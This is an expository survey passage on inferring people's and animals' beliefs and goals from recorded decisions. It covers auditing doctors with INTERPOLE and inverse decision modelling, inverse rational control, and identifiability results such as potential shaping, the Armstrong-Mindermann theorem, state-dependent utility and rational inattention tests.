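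A neural network trained only to copy the doctor, with no account of the doctor's beliefs, predicted when testing would stop almost as well as INTERPOLE did. Its error was 2.22, compared with 2.14 for INTERPOLE. An auditor therefore cannot take accurate imitation as proof that an explanation is right.

The simulation was also easier than a real audit because the researchers told the algorithm how consistent the doctor was, that the disease did not change, and what the doctor believed before any tests. They supplied the starting belief because the algorithm could otherwise offset an error in it with an error in the believed accuracy of the test. For example, a doctor who knows the real accuracy but starts out 80% sure that the patient is healthy will reach 90% after two negative results, just like the doctor who overrates the test. If both doctors always declare patients healthy at 90% and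 never earlier, they first disagree about doing so after seven tests, four negative and three positive, and few hospital records contain that many. By then the doctor who overrates the test is 91% sure and stops, while the other is 86% sure and wants another result.

### Scans for Alzheimer's disease

The researchers then used data on real patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a database of 1,737 people who had check-ups every six months. The possible states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. Patients took a cognitive test at almost every visit, and the doctor decided whether to also order an MRI scan. After the researchers removed incomplete and irregular visits, 1,626 patients remained, typically with three visits each.

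INTERPOLE flagged 6.5% of patients as diagnosed late. In these cases, the doctor skipped a scan that was more likely than not under the fitted policy, and a later scan raised the inferred belief in one diagnosis to at least 90%. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, and a scan at the third visit made impairment nearly certain, possibly a year later than necessary.

The method also classed 19% of scans as uninformative, meaning that the result barely changed the doctor's inferred belief and no other result would have changed it much either. The second condition avoids faulting doctors for scans that look unnecessary only in hindsight. One patient's later scans hardly changed the doctor's belief, but they were worth ordering because a different result could have shifted it sharply towards mild cognitive impairment.

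An auditor can use these percentages to choose which files to open, but they are poor grounds for criticising anyone. The fitted policy was not good at predicting who would get a scan. It scored 0.60, about the same as the neural network, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A skipped scan that looks like an oversight may therefore be the model's prediction error. The standard for comparison is also what doctors in the database usually did, so a mistake they all made would not show up.

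The breakdown by sex also seems inconsistent. One table shows belated diagnoses for 7.2% of women and 6.0% of men. In another, women make up 45% of all patients but only 39% of those with belated diagnoses. If both tables count patients, at least one is wrong, and an auditor looking for unequal treatment would reach opposite conclusions depending on which table they used.

In a survey of nine clinicians from four countries about how INTERPOLE presents a case, all nine preferred a diagram of the doctor's changing beliefs to the raw record of tests and decisions. Seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function as a description of a policy. The survey asked only which picture best expressed a given hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis was true. One clinician liked the triangular belief diagrams but disagreed with their explanation of the case. According to this clinician, international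 guidelines recommend MRI to rule out other causes of impairment, such as those that need surgery, and the worsening cognitive scores had already revealed the patient's condition. None of the model's three states represents another cause, so if doctors ordered scans to rule out other causes, INTERPOLE could not have inferred this even with data from more patients.

### Fixing the standard and inferring the rest

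INTERPOLE shows an auditor what a doctor believes and how confident the doctor must be to act, but not the goals behind that threshold. A doctor who waits for 90% certainty may dread missing a disease, or may just see little downside to more tests. Hüyük's group left rewards out of the model partly because including them would make each step of the fit at least as computationally hard as solving a planning problem over all possible beliefs.

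Inverse decision modelling, a framework from Jarrett and colleagues in the same research group, reintroduces utilities and lets the auditor choose them. The auditor divides the model's parameters into normative ones, which the auditor fixes as a standard, and descriptive ones, which the algorithm infers. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fixes the decision-maker's rationality and infers the reward. A hospital may prefer the reverse, since it can often say how it weighs a wrong diagnosis against the cost of a test. It can then estimate how far a doctor who should share those values departs from the best way of pursuing them.

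The paper's example has three descriptive parameters. One, flexibility, is how far expected utility moves the doctor away from a default, such as a clinical guideline. At zero, the doctor follows the default whatever the patient's condition, and at very high values the doctor always takes the action that seems best. If the default gives every action the same probability, flexibility is the same as β in softmax choice.

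Optimism describes how the doctor's picture of the world bends towards what the doctor would like to be true. The doctor is unsure how accurate the tests are and how the disease progresses, and considers several possible models of them:

weight on a model ∝ neutral weight × exp(optimism × value of the doctor's prospects if that model is true)

When optimism is zero, the doctor weighs the models according to the evidence. A positive value gives more weight to the hopeful models, and a negative value gives them less. Suppose a test may be either good or mediocre, the evidence favours neither, and the doctor's prospects are two units better if it is good. With an optimism of 0.26, the doctor puts a 63% probability on the test being good, instead of 50%.

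Adaptivity is how easily a decision-maker accepts surprising changes of belief. A perfectly adaptive doctor changes their mind as often as the evidence requires and doesn't find it a burden. A less adaptive doctor finds each surprising change burdensome, and may therefore prefer to stop testing early.

Two simulated doctors usually diagnosed disease after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would have waited for a third. One was optimistic and read too much into each result. The other read the results correctly but had low adaptivity and settled for less evidence. For both, a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good. Ordinary IRL estimated that ratio at 2.7 for the optimist and 2.6 for the other doctor, a difference well within the margins of error. An auditor relying on these estimates would have wrongly concluded that both cared too little about mistakes. The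 new method, which has the extra parameters, used 1,000 simulated cases to tell the two doctors apart.

It could do so because the researchers had fixed the utilities at their true values. In a real audit, the standard specifies what the doctor should value, and a doctor who values something else will appear to have a bias. Of the two doctors with the 25% biopsy threshold, Doctor 1 knew the odds and thought a missed cancer three times as bad as a needless biopsy, while Doctor 2 halved the odds and thought it six times as bad. Both will appear to halve the odds if the auditor fixes the ratio at six, and to know them exactly if the auditor fixes it at three. Either way, the auditor is wrong about one doctor and cannot tell this from the records.

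Jarrett's group applied the method to the same Alzheimer's database. Their standard subtracted one unit for each scan and added 2.5 units once the doctor was more than 90% certain of any diagnosis. The estimated optimism was 0.26 across all patients. It was below 0.002 for patients with the ApoE4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and lower still for women and for patients over 75. Doctors thus appeared mildly optimistic in general and almost exactly neutral about patients in high-risk groups. The researchers note that this fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

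The clinician's objection about scans applies here too. Under this standard, a scan is worth ordering only if it helps the doctor become certain about the patient's cognitive state. If a doctor orders one to rule out a tumour, few explanations are available within the model, and one of them is that the doctor is too optimistic about what scans reveal. The estimates for high-risk groups might then reflect differences in why doctors ordered scans rather than any difference in optimism.

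### What "as if" means

Jarrett and colleagues call the parameters "active specifications" and the fitted model an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour. They claim that the clinician acts as a simulated doctor with those parameters would act, not that the clinician's brain contains an optimism setting. They describe the fit as a projection, in which the algorithm finds the behaviour closest to the real records out of all the behaviour the model can produce. It will find a closest match even if the real doctor reasons in a way that the model cannot represent, so the auditor also needs to know how close the match is.

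An as-if description is still useful because it lets an auditor compare doctors, hospitals or groups of patients on one scale and look into the unusual ones. Similarly, Hüyük and colleagues offer INTERPOLE as a yardstick, not as a way to identify anyone's real intentions.

The description is less useful for choosing a remedy. A doctor who acts as if they overrate a test may really overrate it, but they may also be short of time or have a private reason to stop early. Giving them the correct figures would help only if they overrate the test. Jarrett and colleagues leave open how far the data can distinguish between these explanations.

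### Optimal for the wrong world

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with animals, which cannot report their beliefs. Their method, inverse rational control, infers beliefs and rewards together. It assumes that an animal does the best it can given how it understands the world. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, defined "rational" as "optimal but for the wrong model" in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. The researchers build a set of artificial agents, each with the best policy for a different possible world, and give them all the animal's task. They then attribute the assumptions and preferences of the agent that behaves most like the animal to the animal itself.

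Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tested the idea on a simulated animal with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can rest, walk between the boxes or press a button to open one. Walking and pressing both reduce its total reward.

Here the hidden state changes by itself, so T matters. In each time step, food has a 15% chance of appearing in the first box if there is none, and a 5% chance of vanishing if there is some. The simulated animal believed that these chances were 20% and 10%. Ignoring the coloured light, an animal that has just emptied the box should put the chance of food in it at 15% after one step and 27% after two. The simulated animal put it at 20% and then 34%, which gave it reason to come back too early.

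From 5,000 time steps, the algorithm recovered the animal's assumptions and costs approximately. The inferred animal expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the simulated animal did, which should have made it press the button more. But the algorithm also overestimated the cost of pressing, which offset this effect. When Wu and colleagues simulated an animal with the inferred parameters, it acted much like the original, with similar waits between presses and similar times at each box. Comparing the two animals' behaviour would therefore not have exposed either error. The researchers expected more data to reduce the errors.

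The method also assumes that the experimenter records everything the animal observes. That is reasonable for a coloured light in a laboratory. But if a doctor acted on something they saw and didn't write down, an auditor who applied the method to the patient's chart could wrongly conclude that the doctor had a false belief.

Later work extended the approach to positions and movements that vary continuously. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) recovered the internal model of another simulated agent in this setting. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies related mathematics to experiments in which people follow a moving target. Someone who follows it sluggishly may see it poorly or may be saving effort, so the model includes both the person's uncertainty about where the target is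 and how effortful they find moving. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, describes a task in which people learned how long events tended to last at two locations. Their beliefs about where the next event would occur changed from moment to moment, and these beliefs, rather than the image on the screen, determined where they looked. The review concludes that it is becoming possible to model this kind of behaviour.

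### Do the inferred beliefs match the brain?

Brain recordings might show whether an animal actually holds an inferred belief or only acts as if it does. If the method infers from a monkey's choices that it is 70% sure of finding food, and a signal in its brain rises and falls with the inferred probability, that signal is evidence for the belief independent of the choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* similarly used probes to measure a language model's beliefs separately from its moves.

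The direct evidence for inverse rational control so far comes from simulations. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) inferred artificial agents' beliefs from their behaviour in the feeding-box task and found those beliefs in the agents' neural activity. This shows that the analysis can work when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for an animal.

To look for inferred beliefs in real brains, researchers also need what Pitkow calls a linking hypothesis, a theory of how neurons represent a belief. Neurons might represent a probability, its logarithm, or a series of samples from the possibilities. If researchers failed to find an inferred belief in neural activity, they could not tell whether the inferred belief or the linking hypothesis was wrong.

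The closest evidence from animals comes from Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024), *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*. Pitkow and Paul Schrater, who both helped develop the method, were among the co-authors. Two monkeys moved freely between two food boxes while a wireless device recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning. Food became available after a random delay and stayed until the monkey pressed a button, so a longer wait always meant a better chance of food. The monkeys seemed to understand this. Compared with their next wait after a successful press, they waited 10% longer when a short wait had brought no food and 42% longer when a long wait had brought none, as one would expect if they had been more confident of finding food after the long wait.

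The researchers could estimate from the neurons how long the monkey had waited and what share of its recent food had come from that box. These neural estimates predicted the monkey's next choice better than the true values did, which supports this section's central idea that behaviour follows a decision-maker's own estimate of the situation more closely than the situation itself. Shahidi and colleagues found the signals with canonical correlation analysis, which identifies patterns of neural activity that vary with measured features of the task. They did not compare the recordings with beliefs inferred from the monkeys' choices, so the study does not test inverse rational control.

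## When do different beliefs and goals produce the same actions?

An auditor could not tell apart the two doctors who order the same biopsies, no matter how many of their patients the auditor studied. Something is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single out one answer. Often the data would only narrow the answer to a set, which makes it partially identifiable. The size of the set depends on what the auditor already knows. If the auditor knows what the decision-maker believes and how they plan, one formula covers most of the remaining uncertainty about their goals. If the auditor doesn't know the beliefs, a stronger belief can explain the same actions as a stronger desire. If the auditor knows nothing about the planning either, any goal fits the records.

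### Different rewards, same policy

Even when an auditor knows the beliefs and the planner, different utilities can produce the same actions. As the umbrella example showed, doubling all the utilities or adding the same amount to each leaves a perfect planner's choices unchanged. In softmax choice, doubling the utilities has the same effect as doubling β, so an auditor who doesn't know β can't tell from the records whether someone cares more about the outcomes or makes fewer mistakes. This ambiguity does little harm, because the decision-maker ranks the outcomes in the same order either way.

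Sequences of decisions bring a more serious ambiguity, because someone may take a step for its own sake or for what it leads to. Give each state s any number h(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

Each step's reward now includes the discounted potential of the state the step is expected to lead to, minus the potential of the state the decision-maker is leaving. The next step's subtraction cancels this step's addition, so every plan that starts in state s changes in value by the same amount, −h(s), and the choice between plans stays the same. Computer scientists call this potential shaping.

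In a hypothetical benefits office, each claim is new, checked or decided. The officer can decide a new claim at once or check it before deciding. Later rewards are not discounted. The "checked" state has a potential of 6, and the other two states have a potential of zero.

| Step | Officer 1's reward | Change from the potentials | Officer 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a new claim | −1 | +6 | 5 |
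| Decide a checked claim | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Decide a new claim unchecked | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Officer 1 finds checking tedious but likes making a well-founded decision. Officer 2 enjoys checking and dislikes deciding the claim afterwards. For both, checking and then deciding is worth 4 and deciding at once is worth 3, so with β = 1 each checks 73% of claims.

Now suppose the office sends every checked claim to a supervisor, who decides it. Officer 1 loses the only reason to check and checks 2% of claims, while Officer 2 loses only the unpleasant part of checking and checks 88%. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards related by potential shaping predict the same behaviour only while actions keep the same effects. But if the office instead paid a bonus worth 2 for each check, both officers would check 95% of claims. An auditor who can't tell the officers apart could therefore recommend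 the bonus with confidence, but not sending checked claims to a supervisor.

Under softmax choice with fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, any two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recounts. A perfect planner's choices reveal less, so if Officer 1 checked every claim without fail, the auditor would learn only that the reward for checking was above −2. More rewards also fit the same choices if the reward may depend on what happens next as well as on the state and the action, because choices then reveal only the average reward over the possible outcomes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes this case in its analysis.

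One reward in the set is useless to an auditor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that the logarithm of the policy itself always fits:

r(s, a) = log P(action a | state s)

For both officers, this gives −0.31 for checking a new claim, −1.31 for deciding it without checking and zero for deciding a checked one. These numbers reproduce the officers' behaviour perfectly, but they only restate how often the officers take each action as a preference for acting that way.

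### What economists fix in advance

To arrive at a single reward, economists who use dynamic discrete choice models usually start by assuming a discount factor, accurate beliefs (rational expectations) and a distribution for the part of the reward they can't see.

That still leaves one unknown potential for each state. With ten states and three actions per state, the economist has 30 rewards to find. The three choice probabilities in any state must add up to one, so the records provide only 20 independent probabilities. Economists can make up the difference by assuming a value for the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, or by assuming that all the rewards follow a formula with few unknowns.

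For the benefits officers, an analyst might assume that deciding a claim is worth 5 if the officer has checked it and 3 otherwise. The analyst would then infer from the 73% that checking is worth −1. Another analyst, who assumed that deciding a checked claim is worth −1, would infer that checking is worth 5. Both models fit the data perfectly, and Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

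Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction, in which the researchers assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it. Such an action is harder to find in a hospital. A doctor who does nothing may be sparing a patient unnecessary treatment or neglecting them, so an auditor who set the reward for doing nothing at zero would be assuming part of what the audit is meant to find out.

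### Trading belief against utility

Now suppose that the auditor doesn't know what the decision-maker believes. Let b(s) be the believed probability of state s, and U(a, s) the utility of action a if s is the true state. The decision-maker prefers action a to action a′ when

Σ b(s) × [U(a, s) − U(a′, s)] > 0

Each state adds to the sum its probability multiplied by a difference in utility, and the choice depends only on these products. Multiplying b(s) by k and dividing the utility difference in that state by k leaves the product, and therefore the choice, unchanged.

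Probabilities have to add up to one, so raising one means lowering others, but the same adjustment works in every state at once. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, takes any other belief b\* that gives every state some probability, and rescales the utilities to match:

U\*(a, s) = U(a, s) × b(s) ÷ b\*(s)

The expected utility of every action is then exactly what it was before. Even the softmax errors would be the same.

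Suppose a lender puts the chance of default at 20% and regards a default as 40 units worse than refusing the loan and a repayment as 15 units better. Lending is then worth 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 40 = 4 units more than refusing. Another lender puts the chance of default at 50%, but regards a default as only 16 units worse than refusing and a repayment as 24 units better. Lending is again worth 0.5 × 24 − 0.5 × 16 = 4 units more, so both lenders make the loan. An auditor might want the first lender to care less about losses and the second to look at the default figures again, but can't tell from this decision alone which lender made it.

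The match is exact for one fixed belief. When beliefs vary from case to case, the rescaling has to vary too, so the two doctors with the same threshold would still differ slightly in their softmax errors. Requiring the utilities to be the same for every patient therefore rules out some explanations, but an auditor still can't tell those two doctors apart by their thresholds.

We also can't infer from someone's choices how much they care about a state that their action doesn't affect. Adding 1,000 to the utility of every action in the state where the borrower repays would leave the differences in utility between actions unchanged. A lender who strongly wants the borrower to prosper and one who is indifferent can make identical loans.

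### The debate over Savage's assumption

Savage's method of deriving probabilities from preferences seemed to avoid this problem, but only by assuming that a given outcome, such as winning $100, is worth the same in every state of the world. When this assumption fails, economists call utility state-dependent. The economist Robert Aumann exchanged letters with Savage about the problem in 1971. His letter appeared as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), in an appendix to a paper by Jacques Drèze.

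Tsakas adapts an example from that correspondence. A man is paralysed, and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and the most she will pay for it is $10,000. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, that price implies she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she would much rather have money when he is well enough to enjoy it with her. The same price fits a 50% belief if a dollar is worth nine times as much to her when he recovers, and her real belief of 10% if it is worth 81 times as much.

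Paying her for an accurate forecast wouldn't help. The usual method, a scoring rule, pays people more the closer their stated probability is to what happens. Tsakas calculates that under a common scoring rule, she would maximise her expected utility by reporting 90%, because money matters so much more to her if he recovers. Such payments are bets on the outcome, and Tsakas shows that no payment scheme of this kind can guarantee honest answers from people who have a stake in that outcome.

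Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was prepared to put up with it until someone found a better approach. This was reasonable for his purposes. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), early decision theorists wanted to predict choices between gambles and to put subjective probability on a sound footing, not to measure what people actually believed. All the explanations of the wife's offer predict the same insurance purchases. But suppose the husband's employer will extend his contract only if he is more than 80% likely to recover, and takes the wife's belief as a good guide. The employer would then extend the contract because it wrongly inferred that she thinks recovery is 90% likely. Like the employer, an auditor deciding whether to correct someone's beliefs needs to know what that person actually believes.

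Attempts to solve the problem use more than ordinary choices between gambles. Drèze argued from 1961 onwards that beliefs can be inferred when people can influence which state occurs, as the wife might by paying for better care. Edi Karni and colleagues proposed in 1983 to ask people what they would choose if the states had given probabilities. Karni later designed a payment scheme whose estimate approaches the true belief as the payments grow without limit, but such payments would be ruinous with real money. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) also uses more than observed decisions, recovering utilities from a person's ranking of probability distributions over what would happen under each possible decision.

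Theorists still disagree about how much extra information is necessary. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) rejects the common view that the problem is solvable only when people can influence the outcome. None of these solutions uses only records of what someone chose, which are often all that an auditor of past decisions has. Auditors also can't adopt Savage's assumption for convenience, because the value of a biopsy is quite different for patients with and without cancer, and the size of that difference is part of what auditors are trying to learn.

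### When the planner is unknown

So far the auditor has known how the decision-maker turns beliefs and utilities into actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The explanation most people would give is that the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. The same behaviour also fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later, or one who enjoys writing through the night.

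Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity has no limit. They treat the planner as a function p that takes in a reward function R and produces a policy π. Here, false beliefs count as part of the planner too. Their theorem says:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

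To prove the theorem, let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The observer in the theorem already knows what the decision-maker would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help.

Take a judge who releases defendants unless they have missed a court date before. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" explanations that would fit this judge, or anyone else:

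- The judge wants nothing at all and follows the rule regardless.
- The judge gets a reward of 1 for each action that follows the rule and zero for any other, and always takes the action with the greatest immediate reward.
- The judge gets −1 for each action that follows the rule and zero for any other, and always takes the action with the *smallest* immediate reward.

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the records equally well. If the records fit a judge who wants defendants to return to court and is fairly good at getting them to, they also fit a judge who wants defendants to flee but is just as good at stopping them.

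The cost of choosing the wrong explanation can be high. The regret of a policy under a reward function is how far its value falls short of the best that any policy could achieve. Suppose an assistant takes over from the judge and tries to serve the judge's goals. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

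Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret, the gap between its value and the best policy's, is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies might give them values of 10 and 0. An assistant whose policy is worth 7 then has a regret of 3. If the judge's real goals are the exact opposite, every value changes sign, so the best policy is worth 0, the assistant's is worth −7, and its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. This bound applies to the worst case and does not show how often that case would arise.

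### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any planner and reward that fit the judge can be run to produce the judge's policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. A degenerate explanation needs only the program for the policy and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The mirror image of a sensible explanation is also about as simple as the original, since it needs little more than two minus signs.

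They also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones, because sensible explanations have to record which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. The first two degenerate explanations don't need this information, because in them nobody ever makes a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that calls this effect a bias has to include its size for each product.

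This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet that condition, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

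In the paper, the claim that sensible explanations are more complex is only a conjecture. The shortest program for the judge's policy might work by taking the judge's real goals and planning for them as the judge does, mistakes included. The sensible explanation would then be the simplest, and each degenerate one would be slightly longer. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so one that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. But the choice of programming language could easily determine which explanation is ten bits longer, and no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. So even if the conjecture is false, an auditor can't settle a dispute about a judge's motives by comparing the complexity of the explanations.

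### What auditors know about planners

The theorem also assumes that the observer knows nothing about the planner, which is rarely true of an auditor. An auditor knows, for example, that doctors have trained for years and presumably reason about each patient in much the same way. Shah and colleagues asked how much knowledge of this kind would be enough. Assuming that someone plans in the same way across similar tasks is not enough, because the mirror image also satisfies that assumption. They could rule out the mirror image by also assuming either that the person is fairly good at the tasks or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of them.

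They tried both on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, using a neural network to learn how each agent planned. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Their experiments therefore offer a way around the theorem in principle, but little reason to think an auditor could learn a judge's biases from scratch.

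An auditor who knows a decision-maker's bias may learn more about its goals than if it were perfectly rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that irrational behaviour can carry more information about the reward than rational behaviour, provided that the observer models it correctly. For example, if the tempted diner of Evans and colleagues walked straight to the café, the auditor would learn only that the diner prefers it. If the diner gives in to the doughnuts on the way, the auditor also learns that this preference is not very strong. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing how the decision-maker plans, rather than from flaws in its planning.

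Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. To compare goals, the auditor needs the probability of the policy under each one, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all possible planners, so the auditor needs a prior probability P(p) for each one to say how likely any goal was to produce the policy. Every method described so far supplies this prior, often by assuming softmax choice and giving other planners zero probability. Armstrong and Mindermann think people often agree about one another's motives because they share such assumptions. Two auditors who don't share them can infer opposite goals from the same file, so each should state the assumptions along with the result.

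Their last example is a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, given his confidence, that he is ahead. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads Alice to call when combined with the matching belief.

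If Alice were a computer program, an auditor could check whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Even then, the auditor would be assuming that a variable called "card estimate" actually estimates the cards. For a human Alice, the auditor would first have to work out what the signals in her brain stood for.

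## What evidence can separate beliefs from goals?

A different kind of evidence might have helped the auditor in these examples, though more records of the same kind would not have. The auditor could find out which patients had the disease, see how the decision-maker acts when conditions change, or ask it what it believes. Each of these narrows the possible explanations only under an assumption, and the auditor has to judge whether that assumption is reasonable in the case at hand.

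### Checking choices against the truth

Suppose a hospital follows up every patient a doctor has seen and learns who had a certain disease. The table gives each combination's share of all patients.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treated | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Doctor left alone | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The auditor doesn't know what the doctor noticed about each patient. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, found a test that works without this knowledge. A doctor who makes the best use of what they notice cannot gain by replacing one action with another across the board, for instance by leaving alone everyone they now treat. The "no improving action switches" inequalities say this for every action a and every alternative a′:

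Σ P(a, s) × U(a, s) ≥ Σ P(a, s) × U(a′, s)

Here P(a, s) is the share of cases in which the decision-maker took action a and the true state was s, and the sums run over the states. If the inequalities hold for some utilities, a decision-maker with those utilities and some private information could have made these choices without error. If they fail, no private information can explain the choices.

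Let B again be the gain from treating an ill patient and C the cost of treating a healthy one, with leaving a patient alone worth zero. The doctor must not do better by leaving the treated patients alone, so 0.15B − 0.15C ≥ 0, and B is at least C. The doctor must also not do better by treating the untreated patients, so 0.05B − 0.65C ≤ 0, and B is at most 13C. If the doctor's beliefs are accurate, the gain from treating an ill patient is therefore between 1 and 13 times the cost of treating a healthy one. Half of the treated patients were ill, as were one in fourteen of the others, so the doctor's risk threshold for treatment is between 7% and 50%.

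The condition that beliefs are accurate is essential. In an earlier working paper, Caplin and Martin call it their central assumption that decision-makers, even if they perceive little, understand how their perceptions relate to the consequences of their choices. A doctor who always halves the odds of disease gives ill patients half their proper weight, so for this doctor the same table implies that B is between 2 and 26 times C. If the hospital thinks B should be 20 times C, the auditor can conclude that the doctor either disagrees or underestimates the risk, but cannot tell which.

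The test also requires knowing which untreated patients were sick, and hospitals often lack this information. Courts have a similar problem because they can't observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date. Small samples also make the limits imprecise. With 100 patients, the 0.05 in the table represents five sick patients whom the doctor didn't treat. If there had been three, with the other 65 untreated patients still healthy, the upper limit would have been about 22 instead of 13.

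### When attention is costly

The doctor in the table missed a quarter of the ill patients. A closer look might have caught them but taken too long. In what economists call rational inattention, people choose how much to find out by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the effort. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) worked out which patterns of mistakes fit this explanation.

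*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses an experiment by Dean and Neligh that shows how the test works. People looked at 100 red and blue balls and guessed whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct guess earned points, each worth a one-percentage-point chance of a cash prize. People guessed correctly 67% of the time when 5 points were at stake and 71% of the time when 40 were.

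At 40 points, the extra accuracy was worth 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 points. At 5 points, it would have been worth 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. If people chose their effort sensibly, the extra attention must have cost them at least 0.2 points, or they would have made the effort for the small prize too, and at most 1.6, or they would not have made it for the large one. Had people been more accurate for the smaller prize, no cost would have satisfied both limits. Caplin and Dean's condition, "no improving attention cycles", rules out such cases for any number of tasks. For two tasks, it is

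V₁(I₁) + V₂(I₂) ≥ V₁(I₂) + V₂(I₁)

where V₁(I₂) is the value in task 1 of the information that the person gathered in task 2. Here, the left-hand side is 3.35 + 28.4 = 31.75 and the right-hand side is 3.55 + 26.8 = 30.35, so the condition holds. Choices fit the theory of costly attention if and only if they satisfy both this condition and the inequalities about actions. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) showed that the attention condition is a special case of the axiom economists use to test whether a consumer's purchases are consistent.

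Caplin and colleagues also tested whether people's accuracy was fixed, as it would be if eyesight were the only limit. If it were, the two figures, 67% and 71%, should have been equal. They rejected fixed accuracy for this task, for estimating the number of balls, and for picking out the most frequent shape, but not for judging angles, where a larger prize didn't clearly help. Whether accuracy is fixed affects which remedy would work. A doctor who makes fewer errors when more is at stake may be saving effort and need more time per patient, but higher stakes wouldn't help a doctor who already sees as well as they can. The experimenters knew what a correct answer was worth because they had set the prize, while an auditor in a hospital would have to infer that too.

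The standard model of rational inattention resembles softmax choice with a weight for each action:

P(action a) = w(a) × exp(v(a) ÷ λ) ÷ Σ w(a′) × exp(v(a′) ÷ λ)

Here v(a) is the action's true payoff, which the decision-maker can learn about only by paying attention, and λ is the cost of information. The weight w(a) is how often the decision-maker expects to take the action, averaged over the possibilities they consider. Prior beliefs affect behaviour through these weights.

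Suppose that λ is 1 and that a loan is worth 1 to a lender if the borrower repays and −1 if not. The first lender expects 64% of applicants to repay. The second expects 50% to repay but also gets a commission worth 0.26 for every loan. Under the formula, both lend to 92% of the applicants who would repay and 60% of those who would not. An auditor could not tell the two lenders apart from these decisions, even knowing which applicants would repay. If the bank charged both lenders 0.5 for each loan, the first would lend to 37.7% of the applicants who would repay and the second to 43.5%. Changing a part of the payoff that the lender already knows can therefore reveal a difference in beliefs, although here the auditor would need several hundred applicants to be sure of a gap of about six points.

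Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, proved what this approach can identify with three or more options. They divide the payoff into a part the decision-maker knows, such as a price, and a part it is uncertain about. If the researcher observes every fact that affects either part or the cost of information, and those facts vary enough, the data identify the uncertain part of the payoff and the cost of information up to a choice of units. This holds even if the decision-maker's beliefs are wrong and the researcher does not know them. With additional strong restrictions on the known part, the data also identify the beliefs.

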